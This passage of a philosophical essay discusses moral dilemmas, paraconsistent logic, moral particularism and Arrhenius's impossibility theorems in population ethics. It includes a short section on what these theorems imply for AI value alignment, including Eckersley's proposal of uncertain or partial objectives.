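Beirlaen agrees with Williams about conflicts but objects that people need agglomeration for ordinary reasoning. Suppose the law requires Smith to fight or do alternative service, and Smith, as a pacifist, ought not to fight. He should conclude that he ought to do alternative service, but he can do so only by combining the two obligations. Beirlaen proposes that we combine obligations only when the person can meet them all. This allows Smith's conclusion without implying that Mary ought to be in two places at once.

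A second argument against dilemmas uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can". It assumes that no action is both obligatory and forbidden, and that if you ought to do one thing, you ought not to do anything incompatible with it. Mary ought to be at the gym, which rules out being at the airport, so she ought not to be at the airport. But she promised to be there, so she also ought to be, which contradicts the first assumption. Kant's argument that duties cannot conflict is very similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds these assumptions harder to deny than those in the first argument, so Williams's proposal leaves part of the problem unsolved.

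Defenders of moral dilemmas usually reject the assumption that an obligation extends to everything that meeting it necessarily involves. There is reason to doubt this assumption even apart from dilemmas, since helping a robbery victim necessarily involves a robbery having happened, but we don't think the robbery ought to have happened. A defender can still accept that obligations extend to some consequences, as long as obligations don't extend to the consequences of unlucky facts.

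### What regret can prove

The most famous argument for moral dilemmas appeals to how people feel afterwards. Sartre's student will feel guilty whether he goes to fight or stays with his mother. Williams and Marcus thought such feelings are appropriate, not just understandable. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, then the student does wrong whatever he chooses.

Opponents reply that the student should feel regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely, but she has done nothing wrong. Anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt and not just regret is assuming that he is in a dilemma. Guilt may not always imply wrongdoing either. A careful driver who kills a child he could not have seen will probably feel guilty, and we would find it strange if he calmly said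 he had nothing to feel guilty about.

This argument seems inconclusive to me. When we fail to meet an obligation, we are clearly left with something, such as a reason to apologise or make amends. But Kant's distinction between duties and grounds of obligation explains this. Someone who misses the lunch to help the injured stranger should still explain their absence to the friend, even though they did nothing wrong.

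Cases like Sophie's do not depend on feelings. Opponents say that her only obligation is to save one child or the other. This reply is natural when two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, since few would accuse the rescuer of wrongdoing. It is less convincing in Sophie's case, where every option seems forbidden because the guard has made her take part in her child's death.

A total utilitarian who thinks we should always bring about the best outcome will deny that any of these cases is a dilemma. Each outcome has a total, and if two totals tie for the highest, the person may choose either. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, points out that utilitarianism can still give two people obligations that they cannot both meet. Sally and Frank have each promised their daughter a particular doll, the only shop in town has one left, and neither knows about the other's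 promise. If we judge acts by their foreseeable consequences, each of them ought to buy it. This is not a contradiction, because agglomeration and "ought implies can" apply to what a single person ought to do.

### True contradictions

A dialetheia is a true claim whose negation is also true. Philosophers who believe in dialetheias have often looked back to Kant's antinomies. G. W. F. Hegel thought that Kant had discovered something important and then drawn back from it by blaming the contradictions on how human reason works. He accused Kant of being too tender towards the world to admit that the contradictions belonged to it. Hegel also thought that such contradictions arise everywhere, not just in Kant's four cases. But he believed that thought moves beyond each contradiction to a richer idea, so scholars disagree about whether he would have accepted dialetheias in the modern sense.

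The logician Graham Priest uses the antinomies more directly. When we try to think of everything of some kind as a whole, we can argue both that something must lie outside it and that nothing can. Kant avoided the conflict by denying that the world is a complete whole. Priest thinks we cannot avoid talking about such wholes, and that the contradictions about them are true. He finds the same pattern in modern set theory, where for every set there is a larger one, yet the set of all sets should be the largest. His case therefore does not depend on Kant's own proofs, which Russell and others have challenged. It depends more on the paradoxes of logic, such as the sentence "this sentence is false", which seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true.

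In ordinary logic, every claim follows from a contradiction, so accepting even one, such as that Z is both better than A and not better than A, would be disastrous.

1. Z is better than A.
2. So either Z is better than A or the moon is made of cheese.
3. Z is not better than A.
4. So the moon is made of cheese.

A paraconsistent logic is one in which this argument fails. In Priest's version, a claim can be true, false or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion can never be only false when every premise is true or both. Suppose "Z is better than A" is both true and false, and the claim about the moon is only false. Step 2 is then true, because one of its two halves is true. Step 3 is also true, because it denies something false. But step 4 is only false, so the inference from steps 2 and 3 to step 4 is invalid.

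We use that inference, from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, all the time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* compares losing it to the replacement of Newton's physics, which still works well at ordinary scales. We can keep using the inference where no contradictions arise. But Smith's reasoning about military service also relies on it, so a moral logic built on Priest's no longer guarantees Smith's conclusion. Accepting a paraconsistent logic does not require believing in dialetheias. Most logicians who work on these systems want them for reasoning sensibly with mistaken or conflicting information.

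Moral conflicts can cause a similar problem. Helen Bohse's example concerns identical conjoined twins who will both die unless doctors separate them, although only one can survive the operation. The doctors ought to save the twin on the left. But they have equally good reason to save the twin on the right, so they also ought not to save the twin on the left. Together, these obligations require the doctors to both save and not save the same twin. In standard logics of obligation, it then follows that every act is obligatory for them.

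Williams avoids this by not combining the obligations. Bohse's *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas* (2005) argues that we should keep both the dilemmas and the principles about obligation, because both rest on intuitions basic to morality. It proposes accepting the resulting contradiction as both true and false, and using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

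*Tolerating Inconsistencies* (Mishra and Sarma, 2022) applies this kind of logic to Arjuna, a prince in the Indian epic *Mahabharata*. He ought to fight to recover a kingdom that his relatives have unjustly taken, and he ought not to kill them. In such logics, a person ought to do whatever they do in every ideal world. If Arjuna ought to kill his relatives and ought not to, then in every ideal world he both kills them and does not. The logic prevents absurd conclusions about his other duties, but no one could meet the standard it implies.

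Weber (2007), in *On Paraconsistent Ethics*, accepts that some acts are both obligatory and impossible. He calls them "hypererogatory", a play on "supererogatory", which describes good acts that go beyond duty. Vacek (2024), in *Moral Dilemmas Reconsidered*, quotes Weber's example of a leader who wins elections by cheating. The opposition must remove him, but it can do so only by cheating, which would put another cheat in office. So the opposition must cheat and must not cheat. Williams could redescribe this case as he did Agamemnon's. The opposition ought to remove a corrupt leader and ought to campaign honestly, and it could do both if the leader counted the votes fairly. Calling the case a true contradiction adds something only if we keep the principles that Williams would give up.

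Vacek thinks we should expect contradictions in morality because moral laws are more like laws of logic than laws of nature. They systematise how a community reasons and acts, different systems can be equally valid, and nothing guarantees that their rules are consistent. He admits that his account "exacerbates, rather than solves" the debate. It also makes the contradictions look reducible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a country in which one law gives all landowners the vote and another denies it to everyone who is not white. A judge there has to deal with the case of a black landowner without concluding that anything follows from the contradiction, but the obvious remedy is to change the law. If moral rules come from a community, it can presumably change them too.

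### What a contradictory ranking would tell us to do

Bohse's twins and Weber's election concern what someone should do, whereas the mere addition paradox concerns which population is better. Given completeness and transitivity, the three beliefs behind the paradox imply that Z is both better and worse than A. This argument uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can", so rejecting those principles does not remove the contradiction.

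Marcus's test does not help much either. Even with a contradictory ranking, people can obey the rule that we should always choose the better of two populations in a world where nobody ever has to choose between A and Z, so the rule passes the test. But Z is still both better and worse than A in that world, because the comparison does not depend on what anyone can do there. Williams set aside principles that conflict in every conceivable world, such as believing that one ought to avoid all blood sports and ought to go foxhunting, because he doubted that they raised any interesting questions of their own. He also thought that conflicts of obligation differ from conflicts of belief, since an obligation that loses can survive as regret, but you stop holding a belief once you decide it is false. Someone who comes to think that Z is better than A therefore drops the opposite belief and has no unmet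 duty left over.

To accept the paradox as irreducible, we would therefore have to accept a dialetheia or give up a principle such as transitivity. Suppose we accept that Z is better than A and also that it is not, and that we ought to choose a population exactly when it is better. Then we ought to choose Z, and it is also not the case that we ought to. This favours Z, because having no obligation to choose Z is not the same as having an obligation to choose A. We would be obliged to choose A only if we also accepted the stronger claim that Z is worse than A, and then either choice would be wrong.

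Critics object that a moral theory should tell people what to do. Beirlaen compares a contradictory morality to an order to both close a door and not close it. McConnell says a theory can fail to guide us by recommending nothing or by recommending incompatible actions. If two populations are only imprecisely comparable, as Parfit thought, neither is better and we may choose either. If each is better than the other, we are no closer to a decision and do wrong whatever we choose.

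Dialetheists have several replies. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Weber said that his approach at least describes tragic cases honestly, without inventing a "secret consistent comfort". He also said that a contradiction doesn't justify doing whatever we like. Even a contradictory morality can rule some things out. Sophie does worse by refusing to choose, and a world of people in agony is still worse than both A and Z. Paraconsistent logic stops us from deriving the opposites of these judgements from the contradiction about A and Z, as ordinary logic would allow. But Weber admitted that he had not returned to the idea since his early paper, because he did not see how to continue after accepting the contradiction.

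Failing to guide us does not make a theory false, as Temkin said about his own view. The more serious question is whether we are certain enough of the beliefs in the paradox to accept a contradiction. Weber accepts contradictions about sets because he finds it more obvious that every collection is a set than that ordinary logic is correct. It is much harder to be that sure that Z is worse than A, since our judgement may depend on how badly we imagine huge numbers. There are also serious arguments against completeness and transitivity, and as long as we have good reasons to doubt at least one of them, we give up less by rejecting it than by accepting that Z is both better and not better than A.

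## The case that ethical truth cannot be written as a formula

Weber and Bohse think that morality contradicts itself, while Parfit and Nebel think that it leaves some questions open, because two populations can be so different that neither is better and they are not equally good. Moral particularism, the view that moral truth does not depend on general principles, differs from both views. A particularist can hold that A is simply better than Z, but deny that any set of principles yields this and every other correct answer.

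These three claims are distinct, though people often treat them as one. A written list of principles can contradict itself, and a formula can leave some outcomes unranked, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's range of critical levels does. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, quotes Jeff McMahan's worry that any moral theory that is "both complete and coherent" may have intolerable implications. Particularists can agree and conclude that the trouble comes from wanting a theory.

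### McDowell on rules and judgement

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) argues that it is implausible that a person with an adult moral outlook deduces what to do from general principles and the facts of the case. A kind person, for example, needs to do more than be gentle with people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, and a kind person has to notice this. McDowell thinks that however carefully we wrote the rules, a case would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck us as wrong, even though we had not changed our minds. Aristotle similarly thought that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

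McDowell uses an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* to answer the objection that, without a rule, a judge has nothing to be consistent with.

1. We teach a pupil to add 2 each time. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way.
2. Everything he did up to 1000 fits our understanding of the instruction and also fits his. The same would be true of any finite stretch of sums and explanations.
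3. So our confidence that an ordinary pupil will write 1002 cannot rest on having detected an inner mechanism that guarantees it.
4. It rests on the fact that people share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again.
5. If arithmetic depends on this shared sense, then moral judgement can depend on it too and still be consistent and correct.

McDowell uses the example to remove the assumption that only a formula can make a series of judgements rational, not to suggest that 1004 might be right. The argument succeeds, but it gives no evidence that ethics lacks a formula, since adding 2 plainly has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) observes that if Kant's basic moral principle had the same status as an elementary rule of logic, "Kantians could sleep easily". The case against codifying ethics therefore rests on the claim that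 every set of rules eventually goes wrong, a claim McDowell expects readers to recognise from their own experience.

A total utilitarian can also distinguish the standard that makes one outcome better than another from the guide people should use to make decisions. "Buy low, sell high" describes success on the stock market but is useless advice to an investor. The total rule could likewise be true even if nobody could use it to make decisions. McDowell suggests in a note that utilitarianism attracts people partly because they assume there must be a procedure for deciding.

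### Dancy on reasons that change sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, distinguishes absolute principles, such as "breaking a promise is always wrong", from contributory ones, such as "breaking a promise always counts against an action". Contributory principles, which W. D. Ross defended in 1930, allow for conflict, because an action can break a promise and still be right overall. Dancy rejects both kinds. He believes that a feature can count for an action in one case, against it in another, and make no difference in a third, a doctrine he calls the holism of reasons.

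An action's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against a law that interferes with private life, it is a reason to do it. Similarly, wiping a person's brow is considerate, which normally counts in its favour, but not when the person is a torturer. In Dancy's view, the torturer's other activities stop the considerateness from being a reason at all, rather than outweighing it.

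Defenders of principles can build the exceptions in. If a promise gives us no reason to keep it when it was made under duress or requires something immoral, the principle should cover only uncoerced promises to do permissible things. Dancy replies that these added conditions are not themselves reasons. The fact that nobody threatened me allows my promise to count as a reason, but does not itself count in favour of keeping it.

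Even if Dancy is right about that distinction, his doctrine doesn't rule out a formula, because a formula can specify exactly when a feature counts in favour and when it counts against. Under the average rule, adding a person at 50 to ten people at 20 raises the average to 22.7 and makes things better, while adding the same person to ten people at 100 lowers it to 95.5 and makes things worse. Whether the new life makes things better depends on how well off the others are, yet the same formula covers every case. Dancy has said that if reasons vary in this way, any principles that happened to fit them would be "cosmic accidents". Whether that is so depends on what goodness is, since the fit would be no accident if goodness simply were average welfare.

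It is also unclear whether every feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes a weaker view on which some considerations do this and others never do. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, gives a possible example of the second kind, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Utilitarians need this constancy only for welfare. The best counterexamples involve tainted welfare, such as a torturer's enjoyment of his work, and cases in population axiology exclude these by varying only the number of people and their welfare levels.

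### Williams against ethical theory

Williams stated his views most fully in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Moore's *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* explains that Williams believed philosophy cannot provide an ethical theory to guide moral reasoning. It can help people understand themselves better when their reasoning is already guided by something else, such as their upbringing and attachments. Anyone who wants to replace this guidance with a theory has to explain why the theory should have authority over the convictions it overrules. If someone believes that Z is worse than A and a theory implies the opposite, the evidence for the theory consists largely of other convictions of the same kind.

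Williams also saw no reason to expect ethical thought to be simple. The London Review of Books review of *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* describes him as resisting the reduction of all ethical considerations to a single kind. He thought modern people already have too few ethical ideas, so a theory that leaves them with fewer makes things worse. He was more sympathetic to explicit principles in public life, where officials owe people a justification they can examine.

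In *The Alleged Limits of Moral Philosophy*, McGinn objects that this argument counts only against bad theories. We can reject the systems of Kant and Bentham as too simple and still theorise about ethics, and an idealisation that isolates one important thing is harmless if we remember that it is an idealisation. Nebel's rule already recognises two kinds of welfare, and a longer theory could recognise more. The question about authority is harder for theorists to answer. Huemer would reply that a theory can overrule one conviction when firmer ones support it, but this gives the theory only as much authority as those convictions have.

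### Why particularists expect impossibility theorems

Each condition in an impossibility theorem is a universal claim. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, for example, covers every pair of populations of the same size, however many people gain or lose, and however much. We come to believe it by thinking about a few cases in which levelling up looks obviously good. If moral generalisations hold only for the most part, each condition will fail somewhere, and anyone who searches all possible populations for a clash between the conditions will probably find one. A particularist would therefore expect such theorems when people turn sensible rules of thumb into exceptionless laws.

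This explanation is attractive partly because it does not single out one condition as the mistake. Mere addition might usually be harmless and levelling might usually be an improvement, but perhaps not when the gap between the two groups is as wide as in A+. Every condition could then be a useful guide in most cases without being strictly true.

### Whether moral words need a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that particularism would make moral language impossible to learn. We learn "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. We also revise our judgements as we learn more facts. We might think it was wrong to break a promise, change our minds on hearing that breaking it saved a life, and change them back on hearing that it cost many other lives. If wrong actions had nothing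 in common that we could describe without using moral words, the examples would give us no clue about the next case, just as numbers drawn from a hat give no clue about the next number. They conclude that wrong actions must share a pattern that we could describe without using moral words.

McDowell had already thought it remarkable that a pupil can go on correctly after a few examples, but just as remarkable that a pupil could guess a universal formula from them. In his view, people share enough interests and reactions for the examples to change what they notice, without any guessing. This answers the claim that learners must grasp a formula, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith need only the weaker claim that a pattern exists, whether or not anyone can state it. McDowell could agree that kind actions resemble one another and add that only someone who cares about what kind people care about can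 see the resemblance. *Shapelessness and predication* defends this sort of view against the related argument that words apply to things because of how the things are, but leaves open whether the view is true.

A particularist can also say that moral skill, like other skills, sometimes fails in completely new situations, so it need not rest on a pattern that covers every case. But if our moral skill is unreliable in new situations, we should be less confident in population ethics that Z is worse than A, because nobody has ever dealt with a trillion lives barely worth living.

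### Rankings without a formula

The theorems pose a more serious difficulty for particularism. Suppose a wise judge compares populations two at a time and gives a verdict on each pair without using a rule. If her verdicts include the three beliefs in the mere addition paradox, they cannot all be true as long as "better than" is transitive. The proof does not depend on how she reached them. The same is true of Arrhenius's theorem, which covers every complete and transitive ranking of populations, including any that nobody could explicitly define.

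Most particularists accept that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. If they are right, some function takes a full non-moral description of any two outcomes and gives the correct verdict, where a correct verdict exists. Writing the function out may take infinitely many words, and it may explain nothing, so neither side in the debate counts it as a principle. The theorems still apply to it. They also raise a problem by Dancy's own standard, because he holds that consistent beliefs are ones that can all be true together, and the judge's three verdicts cannot.

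Someone who denies that ethical truth can be written as a formula can escape the paradoxes by rejecting a condition in some particular case, by declining to rank some pairs, or by giving up transitivity. McDowell allows that there may not always be one right answer, which would permit the second option, and Temkin's view that the relevant factors change with the comparison resembles Dancy's holism. But all three options are equally open to people who think ethics can be written as a formula, and Nebel's explicit rule takes the second, so denying that it can does not by itself resolve the paradoxes.

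Particularism makes it easier to reject a condition, because the judge need not supply a better rule that says where the exceptions fall. She still needs a relevant difference between the cases she treats differently. In Dancy's examples, the torturer's other activities provide one. But philosophers design a long series of populations so that neighbouring cases differ only slightly in size and welfare, and in nothing else. A judge who accepts the first nine steps and refuses the tenth can therefore cite only a slight difference.

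She might object that such cases are described in too little detail to judge, since a drab Z and a roller-coaster Z can have the same welfare levels and still seem very different. This is a reasonable complaint, but adding detail may not help, because the paradox remains if there is even one fully described set of populations about which she would still make all three judgements.

### The comparison with Gödel

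It is tempting to support particularism with the incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The first concerns any formal system that meets three requirements:

- It is consistent.
- A computer could in principle list its axioms and check its proofs.
- It includes basic arithmetic, with addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

Every such system contains a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. By the second theorem, such a system with slightly more arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

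Ordinary moral thinking is not a formal system, so the incompleteness theorems do not apply to it directly. Particularists would find them especially hard to use, because they deny that there is a system of ethics for the theorems to apply to. A philosopher could write down axioms for population ethics that include whole-number arithmetic, and the resulting system, if consistent, would be incomplete. But the gaps the theorem guarantees are arithmetical. Suppose the system cannot settle a sentence G, and compare ten people at welfare level 100 with ten people who are at 101 if G is true and at 99 if it is false. The system cannot settle which group is better off, but our uncertainty is about numbers rather than value.

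Ranking populations need not involve that much arithmetic either. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers is complete. This theory is enough to compare the total welfare of two populations if their sizes and welfare levels can be specified in it.

The impossibility theorems are also quite unlike Gödel's. Gödel assumed that a system was consistent and found a sentence it could neither prove nor disprove, whereas Arrhenius showed that a list of moral conditions is inconsistent. In ordinary logic, every sentence and its negation follow from an inconsistent list.

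Gödel's work does help particularists in one limited way. If every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false, then arithmetic has definite answers that no computer-checkable system of axioms fully captures, so one can coherently say the same about ethics. The philosopher Richard Holton holds a view like this, on which a principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. McDowell and Dancy make the stronger claim that moral principles have exceptions, which the axioms of arithmetic do not.

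### Giving a machine one objective

*What if Ethics is Provably Self-Contradictory?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks what such a contradiction would mean for people trying to build AI that shares human values. Its main example is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a population containing any number of terrible lives can be better than one of excellent lives if it also contains enough lives barely worth living. The theorem behind this example proves that certain conditions cannot all hold, so it shows that ethics is contradictory only if all of them are true. The post also suggests that if brains and neural networks can handle ethics, philosophers should be able to write down a consistent version, but a network could predict human judgements perfectly by reproducing their inconsistencies.

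In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019) used the theorems to argue that systems making high-stakes decisions, such as medical decision aids and autonomous weapons, should not pursue a single objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the theorems apply however a system acquires the ranking.

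He proposed two alternatives. One is a ranking with gaps. He proved that at least two of the conditions in a cycle must then fall into a gap, because if only one did, the others would imply its opposite by transitivity. The other is to spread probability over many complete rankings. Each of these rankings violates at least one condition, so in a cycle of n conditions, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. In the mere addition paradox, that probability is 1/3 or more for at least one of the three beliefs.

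Eckersley also conjectured that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower people. He admitted that it is hard to say what a machine should do when its ranking has a gap. The machine could ask a person, but that person may hold the same three beliefs.

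## Do our considered judgements really contradict one another?

A person who holds the three beliefs behind the mere addition paradox can still escape it fairly easily. She can decide that the newcomers in A+ do make things worse, that some populations are only imprecisely comparable, or that Z is not so bad after all. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has tried to make each of these responses harder to accept. He has proved six impossibility theorems about the value of populations, each with its own list of adequacy conditions, which are requirements that any acceptable population axiology seemingly must meet. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) gives the full proof of the sixth, his favourite.

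### Weaker premises and a worse conclusion

Parfit's argument begins with the claim that adding lives worth living never makes things worse. Arrhenius replaces this with the much weaker claim that adding such lives is no worse than adding some huge number of people in agony. For the levelling step, he needs only slight losses to one person at a time. He doesn't assume completeness, the view that any two populations can be ranked, but anyone who refuses to rank two populations that one of his conditions ranks has rejected that condition.

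The judgement that people have to give up is also firmer in Arrhenius's argument than in Parfit's paradox. In Parfit's paradox, they have to give up the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false, which many specialists no longer insist on. Arrhenius starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains any number of terrible lives. Someone who gives more weight to suffering than to happiness could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one.

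In *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory*, Cowie (2022) asks readers which of the sixth theorem's five conditions they would deny. In the examples below, welfare levels are whole numbers and neighbouring levels differ only slightly. A life at 100 is excellent, lives at 1 to 3 are barely worth living, and a life at −100 is agonising.

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare level, higher than anyone's in the other, that population is better. A thousand people at 3 are better than a thousand people at 1 or 2.
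- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person is worth it if enough other people go from lives barely worth living to excellent ones. One person at −51 and a billion at 100 are at least as good as one person at −50 and a billion at 3, whoever else exists.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one well-off person is worth it if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. A billion and one people at 99 are at least as good as one person at 100 and a billion at 1.
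- Weak Non-Sadism: some quantity of agony is so great that adding it is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many of them there are. The quantity might be a trillion people at −100.
- Weak Quality Addition: for some number of terrible lives, perhaps also a trillion at −100, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. This holds whoever else exists.

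Every condition except Egalitarian Dominance requires only that some suitable number exist, so anyone who thinks a billion is too few can choose a larger number.

### How the proof works

Arrhenius first turns slight changes into large ones, and then uses them to build a cycle.

1. Apply Non-Elitism to each person at 100 in turn, until the whole group is at 99 along with many people who were at 1. Then go from 99 to 98, and so on. If there are enough people at 1 to begin with, it is at least as good for everyone involved to be at 2.
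2. Apply General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly in the same way. It is at least as good for a whole group to fall from 3 to −100, provided that enough other people rise from 3 to 100.
3. Combine step 2 with Weak Quality Addition. Excellent lives are at least as good an addition as a terrible group and any crowd at 3. If enough further excellent lives offset the terrible group, that mixture is at least as good as having everyone in it at 3. So, for any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any sufficiently large crowd at 3.

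The cycle uses two groups. The base group consists of the trillion people from Weak Non-Sadism and enough others to offset their agony in step 2. The fortunate group contains as many excellent lives as step 3 requires when the base group already exists.

| Population | Who is in it | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fortunate group at 100, the base group at 3 | |
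| 2 | The fortunate group at 100, a trillion of the base group at −100, the rest of it at 100 | Step 2 |
| 3 | Everyone who was at 100 in population 2, and an enormous crowd at 1 instead of the trillion in agony | Weak Non-Sadism |
| 4 | The same people, all at 1 or 2 | Step 1 |
| 5 | The same number of people, all at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it strictly better |

By transitivity, population 5 is better than population 1. But both contain a group like the base group at 3, to which population 1 adds the fortunate group and population 5 adds an enormous crowd at 3. By step 3, population 1 is therefore at least as good as population 5, so no ranking can satisfy both requirements.

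In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas (2016) found and repaired a mistake in the published proof. In Arrhenius's wording of Weak Quality Addition, the number of terrible lives can depend on who else exists. In step 3, the people who already exist include the excellent lives that offset the terrible ones. But the number of excellent lives needed depends on the number of terrible lives, so the choice is circular. The proof works if the same number of terrible lives is suitable whoever else exists, which is how the list above states the condition. This condition is slightly stronger, so the theorem is slightly weaker than Arrhenius claimed. Thomas thinks that violating the new condition is not much less repugnant than violating the old one, though he admits that the difference is hard to understand.

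### What each theory gives up

Each of the main theories breaks the cycle at a different point or for a different reason.

| Theory | Condition it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Weak Quality Addition | A million people at −100 and 1.1 trillion at 1 outrank ten billion at 100. |
| Average | Weak Non-Sadism | If a billion people already live at 100, adding a million at −100 gives an average of 99.8, and adding a billion at 1 gives 50.5. |
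| Critical-level, with a level of 10 | Weak Non-Sadism | A million people at −100 count for −110 million, and 13 million at 1 count for −117 million. |
| Lexical total, which puts higher goods before any amount of lower ones | None, if slight losses never remove a higher good; otherwise Non-Elitism | One person should not lose friendship so that others gain mild pleasure, however many they are. |

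The first three theories produce the same result even if we choose a larger number of people in agony. For the total and critical-level rules, this requires enough extra drab lives. For the average rule, the existing happy population must also be larger.

The average rule sometimes ranks ten thousand drab lives above ten good ones, as it did when ten people already existed at −10. It still satisfies Weak Quality Addition, because the condition lets us add more than ten good lives. If we add a thousand people at 100, the average is 98.9, which no number of drab lives can match.

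More complicated rules also fail to satisfy all five conditions. Sakamoto's formula, which adds a capped total to a geometric mean, avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion but violates two of the conditions. It violates General Non-Extreme Priority because one person at zero welfare reduces the geometric mean to zero. When a large happy population already exists, no number of people rising from 3 to 100 makes up for one person falling from 1 to 0. The formula violates Weak Quality Addition because, if somebody is already at zero, only the capped total still counts, and enough drab lives bring it closer to the cap than any given number of excellent ones.

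Bossert, Cato and Kamaga studied a broad class of rules under which the value of an extra life varies with the size of the population. Given a mild assumption about how the rules behave in the limit, every such rule that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

Someone who rejects transitivity can keep all five conditions. Arrhenius replies that similar theorems about what people ought to choose do not need transitivity.

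### Whether slight steps can add up

Steps 1 and 2 of the proof assume that enough slight changes can turn an excellent life into a drab or terrible one. Philosophers call this assumption Finite Fine-Grainedness, meaning that a finite sequence of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. Thomas's example of a slight difference is the welfare someone gains from eating a gram of chocolate.

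Arrhenius thought the assumption harmless. He doubted that welfare allows endlessly fine distinctions, so he expected each level to have a next one, as whole numbers do. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, points out that this does not guarantee that a finite number of steps connects every two levels. Suppose a welfare level is a pair of whole numbers (h, l), where h measures higher goods such as friendship or knowledge and l measures lower ones such as mild pleasure. We compare h first, and use l only to break ties. Every level has a next one; for example, (1, 2) comes just after (1, 1). But infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1), so no finite number of steps leads from one to the other.

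Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* uses a story by the philosopher Roger Crisp to illustrate why welfare might be like this. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or the life of an oyster with mild, constant pleasure. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's.

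Suppose that a difference is slight only if h stays the same, and that h is positive for excellent lives, negative for terrible lives, and zero for lives barely worth living. Lexical totalism adds up each component across people and compares the totals in the same order. Carlson shows that it meets all five conditions, and Thomas independently made much the same point.

- Egalitarian Dominance and Weak Non-Sadism hold because the view adds up welfare. Raising everyone's welfare raises the total, and lives worth living raise it while terrible lives lower it.
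- General Non-Extreme Priority holds because one person's slight loss affects only l, while anyone who rises to an excellent life adds to h.
- Non-Elitism holds for the same reason. If one person is at (1, 5) and a thousand are at (0, 3), moving everyone to (1, 4) raises the total h from 1 to 1,001.
- Weak Quality Addition holds because excellent lives raise h, whereas terrible lives lower it and drab ones cannot make up for this.

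The proof fails at step 1. Repeated slight losses take someone from (1, 5) to (1, 0) and on to (1, −1), but never to (0, 2). So we don't have to accept that population 4 is at least as good as population 3.

We could restore the proof by listing finitely many levels and treating neighbouring ones as slightly different. But the boundary between higher and lower goods would then have to fall between two neighbouring levels. Non-Elitism would require someone to give up all friendship and knowledge so that enough people could have a little more mild pleasure. Those who think Haydn's life is better than any oyster's have no reason to accept this, so Non-Elitism no longer looks undeniable.

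There is still a good argument for the assumption. Suppose we add one second of slight pain to the best life we can imagine, then another, and later make each second slightly worse. Each change seems small, but after enough of them the life is mostly torture. If each change really is small, a finite series of slight steps leads from the best lives to terrible ones. Carlson's view suggests a reply. He thinks an excellent life needs many kinds of good at once, so getting there from a life of one simple pleasure means adding a new kind of good at some point, and he doubts that such an addition can be arbitrarily slight. However, friendship and knowledge come in degrees, and adding an hour of friendship to an otherwise dull life is not obviously a large change. The assumption is more plausible than its critics allow, but it is a claim about what makes lives good, and the theorem cannot be more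 certain than that claim.

### Replacing slight losses with slight risks

Thornley argues that the lexical view escapes the theorem only if we ignore risk. Almost anything we do could lead to more than one population, so in practice we need to rank prospects. He therefore changes the conditions that impose a slight loss on one person, so that the person instead faces a slightly greater risk of a loss, and a large enough benefit to others makes up for it. With suitable assumptions about how to rank prospects, he proves that the new conditions cannot all hold, even if some differences in welfare cannot be bridged by slight steps.

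The lexical view handles risk badly. Suppose one person is at (1, 0) and a billion people are at (0, 1). A policy would raise each of the billion to (0, 2), but with a probability of one in a trillion the one person would end up at (0, 2) as well. If we compare expected amounts, the policy lowers the expected total of h by a trillionth, so the lexical view ranks it as worse, and would do so even with a billion billion beneficiaries. This is much harder to believe than that Haydn's life is better than any oyster's.

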